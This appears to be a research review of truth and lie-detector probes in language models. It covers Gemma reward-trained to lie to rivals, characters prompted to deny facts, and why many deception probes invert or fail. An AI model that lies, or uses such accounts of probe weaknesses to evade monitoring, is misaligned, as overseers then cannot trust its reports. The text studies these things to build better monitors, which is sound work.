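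In every model, θ went through three phases. In the early layers, the vectors with and without the text were close to perpendicular. They converged in the middle layers, and θ reached its minimum near layer 15 in Llama and Mistral and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. In the later layers, θ stayed level for most datasets and rose again for some. The early angles are probably not very informative about truth, because probes also classify true and false statements poorly in those layers, and the models may not yet have a settled truth direction for the text to rotate.

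The rise in the later layers is more interesting, because it occurred mainly when the text conflicted with the model's knowledge. The ConflictQA dataset pairs each claim with one text that agrees with what a language model learned in training and one that contradicts it. The contradicting texts consistently produced larger angles. In Llama's final layer, they rotated the truth vectors 22 degrees further than an equal number of random-character words did, while the agreeing texts rotated them only 2 degrees further. This comparison may not measure conflict with knowledge well, because ConflictQA was designed for larger models and the four tested models may not have known all the facts.

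The added text usually widened the gap between true and false. In the final layer, the relative magnitude was above 1 in 22 of the 32 combinations of model and dataset, and it ranged from 0.85 to 1.34 overall. Llama showed the effect most consistently, while Mistral's results were evenly split. In the middle layers, the peak was above 1 almost everywhere. If the text had erased the distinction, the relative magnitude would have fallen towards 0, which did not happen.

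However, both measures are limited as evidence about truth because the truth labels cancel out. Relabelling a true statement as false would reverse both of its truth vectors but leave their lengths and the angle between them unchanged. For each statement, the measures describe how the text changes the difference between supporting and refuting it. That difference may include truth, but it also includes everything else that separates the two instructions.

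Adarsh and colleagues also have evidence that does depend on the labels. They added the difference-of-means direction to the model's activations on new statements to see whether the reply switched. At the layer and strength that switched the most replies, more than 98% switched in Llama, Mistral and SmolLM, with and without added text, except on one dataset where Llama's figure was 71%. In Qwen, the share ranged from 11% to 100%. So a direction that separates true from false replies usually still existed after the added text, and it could still change what the model wrote. Choosing the layer and strength this way makes these figures somewhat optimistic.

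### Text that should make no difference

Schouten and colleagues found that irrelevant text also moved their probes' truth readings, which makes a rotation harder to interpret. They gave Llama-2 and OLMo models a premise followed by a statement that it supports or contradicts. For example, the premise that four children are playing in water supports the statement that the children are wet. The premise effect is the probe's reading for the statement after the premise minus its reading for the statement alone. They then replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated sentence, measured how far the reading moved in either direction, and divided this by the premise effect. A result of 1 means that the irrelevant text moved the reading as much as the real premise did.

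On science questions, the average reading of the most accurate logistic-regression probe for the smaller Llama-2 model rose from 0.50 for statements alone to 0.78 after supporting premises, and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones. But its error score was 1.04 when random characters came before the statement and 0.90 when unrelated sentences did. These errors fell to 0.52 and 0.58 when the researchers trained the probe on statements preceded by premises. A probe trained only on isolated statements may not have learned to ignore the text before them.

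*How Context Shapes Truth* similarly found that, in the two smaller models, random text often rotated the truth vectors at least as much as relevant text did. Even in Llama, random characters rotated them about 10 degrees further than real company descriptions did. A large rotation is therefore poor evidence that the model has changed which statements it represents as true.

A short instruction can also greatly change the direction a truth probe finds. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted truth probes to simple statements about cities, once with the statement alone and once after asking the model whether the statement was correct. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Yet when they applied a probe trained without the question to prompts with the question, its performance on the simplest statements dropped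 sharply only at certain layers.

Nearly perpendicular probes can still agree because the plain angle between them also depends on coordinates in which the data hardly vary. Adarsh and colleagues also report plain angles, which may exaggerate how much worse a probe would perform.

Poulis and colleagues also produced a nearly complete inversion without any lying. They trained a probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on statements containing "not". In layers 4 to 10, its AUROC was nearly perfect on the kind of statement it was trained on but close to 0 on the negated statements. By the middle layers, a probe trained the same way worked on both.

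This may be because the early layers register whether the city and the country belong together, which makes a plain statement true but a statement with "not" false. If a probe is trained only on plain statements, the labels can't show whether it has learned to detect truth or just this association. If so, the model probably hasn't combined the fact with the negation yet at layer 7, rather than having lost the truth.

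### Truth and the answer called for

Jayabahu created the same kind of ambiguity with the game in which a model tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The system prompt states the secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1, and the user asks for the value. Each prompt also contains a code, such as "L" for 0 and "K" for 1, and the model replies with one letter. The code changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

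In the main experiment, Gemma-2-9B learned this behaviour through reinforcement learning. It earned 1 point for telling an ally the truth and 1.5 points for lying to a rival. It lost 1 point for lying to an ally and 2 points for telling a rival the truth. By the end of training, it lied in every evaluation trial with a rival.

There are four possible situations:

| Listener | True bit | Answer called for |
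| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one researcher trains a probe for the true bit on ally trials only, and another uses the same trials to train a probe for the answer called for. The two labels are identical on every ally trial, so both researchers give logistic regression the same data and get the same weights. Testing on more ally trials can't show whether the probe detects the true bit or the answer called for, because the two labels always match on those trials.

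On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite. Let *s*₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial with true bit 1, and *s*₀ its score on a random one with true bit 0. As a truth probe, its AUROC is

*P*(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½*P*(*s*₁ = *s*₀).

As a probe for the answer called for, the two classes trade places, so its AUROC is

*P*(*s*₀ > *s*₁) + ½*P*(*s*₀ = *s*₁).

One of the two scores must be higher unless they tie, so the two AUROCs sum to exactly 1. Jayabahu checked this at 751 combinations of experiment and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error. The check only confirms that the code works, because the result follows from the labels alone.

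A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials therefore has an AUROC of 0.994 as a probe for the answer the trial calls for. The first description suggests that the model hid something, while the second makes the result look unremarkable. This doesn't prove the second description correct, because a probe trained on ally trials could have learned either property or a mixture of them. To determine which it learned, a researcher needs trials on which the two labels differ.

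### Adding the rival trials

Jayabahu therefore trained a second probe on ally and rival trials together, labeling every trial with the true bit. As with opposite day in Gemma 3, this forces the probe to use some property other than the answer the model is supposed to give.

In the reward-trained Gemma, the ally-only probe scored 0.006 at the final layer and the mixed probe scored 1.000. This gap held over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0, respectively. Results were similar in reward-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, where the ally-only probe scored 0.056 and 0.023 and the mixed probe scored 1.000 in both. The true bit was still there, and a single linear direction was enough to recover it from rival trials that the probe had not been trained on.

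In Gemma, the ally-only probe still ranked rival trials correctly at layer 16 of 42. It began to deteriorate around layers 24 to 26, and its score was close to 0 for the last third of the network. A developer who had read the probe from an earlier layer would have seen no inversion.

In reward-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral, the cosine between the directions of the mixed probe and the ally-only probe was between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer, or an angle of 54 to 58 degrees. At layer 4, the two probes were nearly the same, with cosines above 0.9. If the mixed probe were just the ally-only probe with its sign reversed, the cosine would be −1.

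Two directions less than 60 degrees apart can rank the same trials in opposite orders, as a simplified example with two coordinates shows. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 or −1 depending on the true bit, and the second is 1.5 or −1.5 depending on the answer called for.

- An ally trial with true bit 1 has the activation (1, 1.5), and one with true bit 0 has (−1, −1.5). The ally-only direction, the difference of their means, is (2, 3).
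- A rival trial with true bit 1 has the activation (1, −1.5), so its score is 2 − 4.5 = −2.5. One with true bit 0 scores 2.5, and the ranking is backwards.
- With both listeners in the training set, the second coordinate averages out and the direction becomes (2, 0), which ranks every trial correctly.

The cosine between (2, 3) and (2, 0) is 0.55, in the middle of the range Jayabahu measured. In this example, the ally-only probe has a coordinate for truth, but its larger coordinate for the answer outweighs it. Real activations may not divide this neatly, and matching one cosine doesn't show that they do.

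Two of the trained models, a version of Llama and a version of Mistral, also fit this picture. They learned to be honest with allies but to give every rival the same value, whatever the bit was, so they lied on about half of the rival trials. Their ally-only probes did not invert and had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. If those probes had detected only the model's upcoming answer, they should have scored about 0.5, because that answer no longer varied with the bit. The models must have kept some truth signal, which may have become detectable once their answers to rivals were no longer consistently the opposite of the truth.

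An inversion can also occur without reward training. Jayabahu told ordinary versions of the models to lie to rivals. The ally-only probe's AUROC was 0.015 in the instructed Gemma and 0.019 in the instructed Qwen, and the mixed probe again scored 1.000 in both. Jayabahu then compared reward-trained and instructed models that were equally reliable at the game, in a version without the letter code. In all eight pairs, the ally-only probe scored 0.000 in both models. An early comparison in Llama had suggested that training to deceive changes the readout more than an instruction does, but the instructed Llama also lied less reliably.

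The mixed probe trained on about 700 examples and the ally-only probe on about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. It is therefore unclear how much of the mixed probe's improvement came from separating the labels and how much from having more data. The finding that the bit is readable still holds, because one successful probe is enough to show it. Jayabahu also didn't keep the mixed probe's AUROC on held-out ally trials, so the published results don't confirm that one direction works equally well for both listeners.

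### Other labels that hide the same problem

The same ambiguity arises outside this game. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had already noted that a probe trained on cases where a model answers correctly could learn either the correct answer or what the model will output. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that a probe trained on cases where the user expects false statements does worse than chance on ordinary statements, but a probe trained on all their datasets together performs well.

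Training new probes for each condition doesn't show whether the truth information survives if the label is the model's output. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements honestly, neutrally or deceptively, and trained separate probes for each instruction. All three sets of probes predicted whether the model would answer "True" or "False". The researchers take this to mean that the factual signal survives and that later layers produce the opposite word. That may be right, but the probes would also succeed if the activations held only the planned answer. Separate probes also can't show whether one direction keeps the same meaning across the three instructions.

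A model's own opinion can confound a probe even when nobody asks the model to lie. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The model usually endorses correct answers, so Lu collected cases where correctness and endorsement conflicted. Probes trained on correctness often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected.

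Lu then estimated a separate direction for each property and tested whether it carried over between mathematical reasoning and factual recall. In all four models, the direction for the model's own judgement carried over, while the one for actual correctness ranked answers worse than chance. So even if mixed training separates truth from one rival explanation in one kind of task, the resulting direction may still fail in another.

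### Frozen and refitted probes can disagree

Jayabahu found that refitting a probe in a new conversation, a natural response when its reading changes, can create an inversion that a frozen probe doesn't show.

Jayabahu tested an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B under 15 system prompts about rivals, without changing the model's weights. The mildest prompt asked the model to consider whether revealing the value was wise, and the strongest ordered it to lie on every request. Jayabahu trained an ally-only truth probe under one of these prompts and applied it unchanged under the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu also trained a new ally-only probe under each prompt.

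| Probe | Range of AUROC on rival trials over 14 prompts | AUROC under the strongest prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | 0.875 to 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Refitted | 0.080 to 1.000 | 0.080 |

Under the strongest prompt, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly but gave opposite labels to almost all of the same rival trials. A researcher with only the refitted probe would conclude that the forceful wording had inverted the model's representation of truth, but the frozen probe showed almost no change. Both probes scored the same activations, so the difference must come from the probes.

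A likely reason is that logistic regression had only about 350 ally trials to train on, while each activation in this model has 4,096 coordinates. Many directions can separate so few examples perfectly, and some include much more of the planned answer than others. A small change in the activations could be enough for training to produce a different direction.

How often the model lied doesn't fully explain the differences. Under two of the prompts, it lied on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials, yet the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Across 12 pairs of prompts with similar rates of lying, the median difference in AUROC between the refitted probes was 0.335. For the frozen probe, it was 0.025 across the 10 pairs where both scores were available. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to the prompt among about 2,000 deception probes, with the design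 of the system prompt accounting for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

Changing the prompt's wording also moved the activations, and from layer 16 onwards it moved them more on rival trials than on ally trials. But this movement doesn't have to change how a good truth direction ranks the answers, and under these prompts it mostly didn't.

Refitting a probe is sometimes better than keeping it frozen. Jayabahu took a mixed direction from a game in which the prompt states the bit and applied it to a game in which the model has to work the bit out. In the reward-trained Gemma, the frozen direction's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a probe refitted on the new game reached 1.000 by layer 24. The frozen probe alone would have wrongly suggested that the bit was missing or reversed.

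A frozen probe's failure therefore doesn't establish that the representation moved, and neither does a refitted probe's. Agreement between the two is more convincing.

### A copied bit or a known fact

The biggest limitation of Jayabahu's main result is that the prompt contains the answer. If a system prompt states that the access flag is 1, the activations may keep a copy of the 1 while the model prepares to lie. Finding that copy is much less significant than finding a belief, and it wouldn't help a monitor check claims whose truth isn't stated in the conversation.

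The game with an inferred bit addresses part of this. One prompt gives the lengths of two queues and defines the bit as 1 if the first queue is shorter. Other prompts reverse the rule, so the bit depends on both the numbers and the rule. When Jayabahu instructed a Gemma model to lie, a mixed probe for the inferred bit was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4.

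At layers 8 and 16, separate probes could perfectly read which position held the larger number and which way the rule went. These two facts determine the bit, but the bit itself was still unreadable at those layers. This makes it unlikely that the truth probe was doing the comparison itself, and suggests that the model computed the result in the middle layers. A probe trained on two kinds of question, such as the one about queues, also worked on two others, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards.

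But this model played much less reliably. It lied on 54.5% of rival trials and answered correctly on 73.3% of the trials that called for honesty. Three attempts to teach a model the inferred version by reward training failed. So nobody has shown an almost completely inverted ally-only probe in a reward-trained model that always lies to rivals and has to work out the truth for itself.

Mallen and colleagues come closer to answering this question for ordinary knowledge. They fine-tuned 96 models, covering 12 sets of questions, to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. For addition, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The prompts didn't state the right answers, so the models had to recall or compute them.

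Probes trained only on Alice's prompts usually still identified the right answer on Bob's, especially in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. The researchers also trained a probe on Bob's prompts with the correct answers as labels. At the final layer, its AUROC was 0.862, close to the 0.867 they obtained on Alice's prompts. So these models retained nearly all of the readable information about the truth while they gave wrong answers. The fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may have helped preserve the original knowledge.

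Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer at which a probe performs almost as well on its training distribution as it does at the best layer. This fits Jayabahu's finding that the ally-only probe in Gemma inverted only in later layers. It would not have helped much with the chakra conversation in Gemma 3, because those readings were already reversed at the first layers where factuality was readable.

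### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can find information that doesn't influence the model's behaviour. Jayabahu tested for influence by adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations. In the reward-trained Gemma that always lied to rivals, this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation.

The ally-only direction tracked the truth less well than the mixed one but affected the answers more. In the instructed Gemma, Jayabahu pushed the activations at layer 32 forwards and backwards along each direction and looked at rival trials whose true bit was 1. The share of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally-only direction and from 37% to 52% with the mixed one. This makes sense if the ally-only direction contains more of the planned answer.

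These results don't prove that the model doesn't use the truth direction. The intervention pushed every activation the same way, which favours one answer whether or not it is true. A better test would remove the information and see whether the model could still lie correctly. Jayabahu tried removing the direction, and the model's behaviour hardly changed, but a newly trained probe could still recover the bit perfectly from the remaining activations. Removing up to eight directions didn't fully eliminate it either, so the experiments don't show whether Gemma needs this representation to lie.

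Schouten and colleagues found somewhat better evidence that a model can use a truth direction. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, they moved a premise's activations towards "false" without directly editing those of the later statement. The probe's reading fell by up to about ten percentage points for a statement implied by the premise and rose for one the premise contradicted. The model's later computations therefore responded to the premise's position along the direction, but they measured this with the same probe and did not check what the model would have written.

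## Role-played characters and lie detectors

If a user asks a model to speak as Charles Darwin in 1882, it may claim that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists no longer believe exists. A truth probe could score the claim as true, as Darwin would, or as false, as the model would in its usual role of helpful assistant. After the chakra conversation, the probe's scores in Gemma 3 matched the character's beliefs.

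Two 2026 studies of characters described in a short prompt found that the assistant's view can remain readable. But the second also found that many published lie detectors fail in this setting.

### Historical characters and their mistakes

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black use characters from the past because their mistakes, such as Darwin's scientific errors, are well documented, and modern models know the correct facts. It's hard to know what a fictional villain believes. The main experiments use the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and 15 characters. Ten are real people, such as Darwin and Marie Curie, and five are types, such as an Athenian chronicler.

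For each character, a language model wrote 120 statements in each of several categories. Four of the categories form a grid, which the researchers illustrate for Darwin in a summary post:

| | Darwin would endorse it | Darwin would reject it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

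The main comparison is between the two kinds of falsehood, which cover similar topics and differ only in whether the character would endorse them. If the role had no effect on how the model represents the character's beliefs, both scores should change by the same amount when the model takes on the role. The researchers define

protection gap = Δ(false, endorsed) − Δ(false, rejected),

where Δ is the average change in the probe's score compared with the model without a character. A positive gap means that the role favours the falsehoods that the character would believe.

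Two of the methods for creating a character change only the context. One uses a system prompt that gives the character's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. The other gives the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the character's name. With the system prompt, the model always identified as the character when asked. With 32 questions and answers, it did so about half the time, and it never recognised some of the more obscure people.

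At layer 56, the protection gap was 0.86 with the system prompt and 0.46 with 32 facts, and it was positive for all 15 characters in both cases. However, the endorsed falsehoods did not move into the range of scores typical of true statements. The changes by category, which the researchers give for layer 30, help explain how a positive gap can arise without this:

| Statements | Change with system prompt | Change with 32 facts |
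| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple facts, true in any era | −2.38 | −3.26 |
| True today, endorsed | −1.61 | −1.84 |
| False today, endorsed | −0.91 | −0.50 |
| False today, rejected | −1.88 | −1.38 |
| Obviously false | −1.99 | −2.14 |

Every score fell, so part of the change is an offset shift. Scores for the character's false beliefs fell the least, so the gap between them and the scores for his true beliefs shrank by 0.70 with the system prompt and by 1.34 with the biographical facts. The smaller gap would make it harder for the probe to tell Darwin's errors from his correct beliefs, even without a reversal.

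The layer-30 figures are only a rough guide. Sturgeon and colleagues trained the probe on text without a chat template. When they tested it on held-out statements inside the template, it did no better than chance at distinguishing true statements from false ones in layers 24 to 30, but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. The gaps at layer 56 are therefore more credible.

It's also unclear how much of the effect depends on the particular character. The researchers replaced the biography with encyclopedia facts, or with facts about the other characters. They write that these controls do not reproduce the gap, but in Llama the controls partly did. At layer 30, the encyclopedia facts gave a gap of about 0.35 and the other characters' biographies gave 0.67, compared with 0.88 for the matching biography. Most of the effect in Llama seems to come from reading about any historical person. The researchers'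 claim does hold for the smaller Qwen3 8B, where only the matching biography gave a positive gap.

The effect was also one-sided, because truths that the character would reject, such as continental drift for Darwin, didn't fall significantly further than truths the character would accept. If Llama had adopted Darwin's whole worldview, those truths should have started to look false. This comparison is less well controlled, because the researchers couldn't match the topics as closely.

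The researchers also trained a separate probe to distinguish endorsed falsehoods from rejected ones. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). They take this as evidence that the truth probe isn't simply detecting what the character would say, but a plain cosine is weak support for that.

Changing the model's weights had a wider range of effects. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning Llama on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of endorsed falsehoods by only 0.05. When a user challenged such a claim, the fine-tuned model stood by it 14% of the time. The model fine-tuned to play Darwin, for example, stayed in character but admitted that the aether was beyond Darwin's competence.

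A more intensive form of character training raised the scores of endorsed falsehoods by 0.12. In a model with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes the model malicious more generally, the scores of falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The first model defended its false claims 62% of the time, and the second did so 56% of the time.

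Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play mostly changes what a model says and leaves its representation of truth almost untouched. For prompted characters, the truth readings did not reverse. But "almost untouched" seems a bit strong, because the protection gap was positive for every character.

### Why Gemma's readings reversed and Llama's did not

Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play as an explanation, but in their experiments the role reversed the readings. The two studies differ in many ways:

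| | Historical characters | Gemma 3 conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the role arises | A system prompt or up to 32 short facts | Many turns in which the model speaks as the character |
| Who makes the claim | The user | The model |
| Where the probe reads | Last token of the statement | The answer word, "Yes" or "No" |
| Probe's training data | Plain statements without a chat template | Questions and answers in chat format, including opposite day |
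| Topics | Outdated science and history | The model's consciousness, chakras |
| What the researchers compare | Average scores of different groups of statements | Right and wrong answers to the same question |
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |

The difference in speaker could well matter, but it probably doesn't explain the discrepancy alone. If a user says that the aether transmits light, a model playing Darwin can process the sentence without committing Darwin to it. In the two-sided argument about consciousness, Gemma's readings changed with each speaker. Von Klinski and colleagues also point out that the user's statements may not be ones the model would ever make in character. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results did not change significantly when they put the statements in the model's own turn.

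The probe's training data could also have contributed. A probe trained on isolated statements has less opportunity to learn the expected answer instead of the truth, because the statements don't answer a question. But it can still be unreliable in a conversation, as its failure at layers 24 to 30 shows.

As for the topic, Llama was probably trained on many texts that explain both that Victorians believed in the aether and that they were wrong. It could use this knowledge to play Darwin while keeping his beliefs separate from the truth. It has no comparably settled account of its own consciousness. This explanation is less convincing for chakras, because there is also plenty of sceptical writing about them.

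If the gap between truths and endorsed falsehoods shrank, some individual pairs might have reversed even though the averages did not. Sturgeon and colleagues did not pair each statement with its negation, so their data don't provide a margin like the one for Gemma.

The length of the role-play is confounded with all of these factors. An informative experiment would use both kinds of probe on the chakra conversation, reading each claim once as a user's statement and once as the model's answer. This would at least show whether the method of reading explains the difference.

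### Default beliefs and the shared-persona test

Von Klinski and colleagues had the models produce the falsehoods themselves. They wrote system prompts for 15 characters who deny facts, such as "You are a staunch flat-earther". The prompts describe the characters without specifying any answers. Five characters are kinds of people who exist today (such as astrologers), five come from fiction (such as a wizard from Harry Potter), and five hold historical views (such as a medieval physician). For each character, they collected roughly 100 yes-or-no questions that the character gets wrong.

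The model also answered each question under an ordinary prompt that describes it as a helpful assistant. The final set has 1,486 questions, with one true and one false answer from each of three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B), for a total of 8,916 responses.

The researchers define a model's default belief as the position its helpful assistant persona consistently takes when it has no incentive to lie. They checked this by sampling five answers to each question under the assistant prompt, and removed questions the assistant got wrong. A response that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie, even if the character would sincerely agree with it. Because the assistant is right about every remaining question, the experiment can't distinguish a probe that tracks default belief from one that tracks truth, but it can distinguish both from a probe that tracks what the character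 believes.

The researchers compare pairs of transcripts that have the same character's prompt and differ only in whether the reply is true or false, a method they call shared-persona prefill. For example, after the prompt for a conspiracy theorist, one transcript contains the reply that the Moon landing was real, and the other contains the reply that the government filmed it on a set. The simplest test compares the assistant's true answers with the characters' false ones, but a probe could score perfectly on it by detecting the prompt, because every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false answer follows a character's prompt.

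They tested eight earlier probes, a version of one of them adapted to chat, and a new probe of their own. The names below combine those of the developers with a short label. These are the results for Llama, with AUROCs averaged over the 15 characters:

| Probe | Training examples | Separate prompts | Shared persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New probe | Facts, negated facts and questions with a forced wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 |
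| Cundy DolusChat | Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt's information | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Zou RepE | Facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | "Yes" and "No" to being deceptive | 0.196 | 0.655 |
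| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false statements in plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Cooney Did-You-Lie | Answers to a follow-up question about lying | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| MacDiarmid Contrast Pair | "Yes" and "No" to being a helpful AI | 0.549 | 0.325 |

Most of the probes seem to work with separate prompts, but some of this success was misleading. With a shared persona, the Goldowsky-Dill RepE probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and the Cooney probe from 0.901 to 0.328, so both usually scored the character's false answers as more honest than the true ones.

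The Cooney probe's reversal makes some sense because the probe reads the activations at the model's answer to "Did you lie?" A sincere flat-earther would answer no after saying that the Earth is flat.

Unusual text alone is not enough to explain the probes' failures. The model would not normally give the true answer after a character's prompt, and this might itself confuse the probes. A control test therefore placed both answers after the assistant prompt, where the false answer is the unusual one. The average AUROC over all ten probes was then 0.798, compared with 0.676 for the shared persona, and the Cooney probe reached 0.991.

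### Likelihood, belief and compliance

In the shared-persona test, the model is more likely to give the false answer than the true one, the character believes the false answer, and giving it complies with the prompt. In ordinary training data, true answers tend to have these properties. Even in the original responses under separate prompts, the true answer had a higher likelihood than the false one in 83.1% of pairs. Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each confounder, in which the wrong answer has the property and the correct answer lacks it.

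- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that gives a point for each wrong answer. After 16 rounds, mostly with wrong answers, a wrong answer to the next question is always more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character named Nora who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. It adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her, so neither answer breaks an instruction.
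- **Compliance.** The prompt demands a number in square brackets. The correct sum appears in round brackets and a wrong sum appears in square ones. Other examples demand round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't give away the answer.

The results for Llama, in the same order as before, were:

| Probe | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
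| Cundy DolusChat | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Zou RepE | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Marks/Bürger Truth | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Cooney Did-You-Lie | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| MacDiarmid Contrast Pair | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |

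The most serious problem is that probes can confuse compliance with truthfulness. Most of them rated a wrong sum in the required brackets as more truthful than a correct sum in the wrong brackets. Every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on the compliance test except Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description, which gave reversed readings in several other tests.

The Cooney and MacDiarmid probes were almost perfect on the persona-belief test but had the two lowest scores in the shared-persona test, so they probably don't just track whatever the character believes. Nora is a weak test case, however, because the prompt only describes her view and the model never has to express it at length.

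The three tests don't fully explain the failures either. The Cundy probe had the lowest compliance score but did very well with a shared persona. In Gemma 4, the Cooney probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 with a shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounders they haven't found.

### Training with forced wrong answers

The new probe is a logistic regression that differs from Marks/Bürger Lie mainly in one kind of training example, called forced-opposite questions. For example, the system prompt tells the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. Both answers go into the training set, and "Yes" is labeled "honest" because it is correct. The wrong but obedient answer gets more than 99% of the probability the model gives to the two answers.

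The effect on the probe can be seen in a simplified model. Let *T*, *L* and *C* stand for truth, likelihood and compliance, each equal to 1 when the answer has the property and −1 when it doesn't. Suppose the probe's score is

*aT* + *bL* + *cC*.

For ordinary facts, all three properties agree, so a true statement scores *a* + *b* + *c*. A probe can classify these examples perfectly with *a* = 0, without using truth at all. For forced-opposite questions, likelihood and compliance have the opposite sign from truth, so a true answer scores *a* − *b* − *c*. Both scores have to be positive if the probe is to get everything right, which requires

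*a* > |*b* + *c*|.

The probe must therefore give truth more weight than the other two properties combined. The training set doesn't force their weights to zero, so in principle a strong enough signal from either one could still cause the probe to make errors in a new setting.

Von Klinski and colleagues added these questions to address likelihood and compliance. The training set contains no characters with false beliefs, yet the probe's score on the persona-belief test also rose, from 0.791 for Marks/Bürger Lie to 1.000. The gain didn't depend on the extra subject matter, because a version with forced-opposite questions only about cities and translations performed almost identically.

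The choice of which token's activations to read was also important. The original Marks/Bürger Truth probe reads the final token of a statement and scored 0.607 with a shared persona. Reading the token that marks the end of the turn raised this to 0.898. Forced-opposite training accounted for most of the further rise to 0.976. It also fixed the compliance failure, which changing the token had barely affected. A study that reads a single unsuitable token could therefore conclude that a character has obscured the truth when it would be clear from the activations at the next token.

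The method also worked in the two Gemma models. With a shared persona, the new probe scored 0.988 in Gemma 4 and 0.900 in Gemma 3, where the Cundy probe did slightly better at 0.934. In all three models, the hardest characters were fictional. For the Harry Potter wizard in Gemma 3, the new probe's AUROC was 0.693. The researchers suggest that a detailed and consistent fictional world may be closely entangled with the model's knowledge of the real one.

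Lampinen and colleagues saw their probe's readings reverse in Gemma 3 during long conversations, even though the probe had similar opposite-day training. The new probe's readings did not reverse overall when the same model played a character described in one sentence. The difference could be due to the length of the conversation or to the choice of token, since the new probe reads the end of the turn and the earlier one reads the answer word. Nobody has reported applying the new probe to the chakra conversation.

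Von Klinski and colleagues tested personas only in single-turn conversations, with one system prompt, one question and one answer. Their results don't show whether the probe would still work when a character develops over many turns, or when a model leaves its assistant persona without being prompted to.

### Broader training data

Another way to avoid confounders is to train on so many kinds of lie that no confounder is common to all of them. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) do this in *Telling FIBS* with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, half of which contain a "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes to be false.

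In most of the dataset, the transcript establishes the truth, so the labels don't depend on which model reads it. About three-quarters of the transcripts take an existing conversation and add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The original answer can be honest or deceptive, and so can the reply to the follow-up. "Yes" is true only if the original answer was honest, so the probe can't rely on the word alone. It also can't rely on whether the original answer was a lie, because a confession after a lie is honest.

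Other transcripts come from deception games and from models under instructions or pressure to lie. For those that use a persona, the researchers wrote a long conversation in which the assistant behaves disreputably, then let a model write the last reply, which was often a lie. They also added replies from elsewhere to these groups of transcripts, so that a probe can't use the model's style as a sign of deception.

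Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested falsehoods that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. In one test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions. They sometimes repeated official positions that the researchers had reason to think the models knew were false. All four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest.

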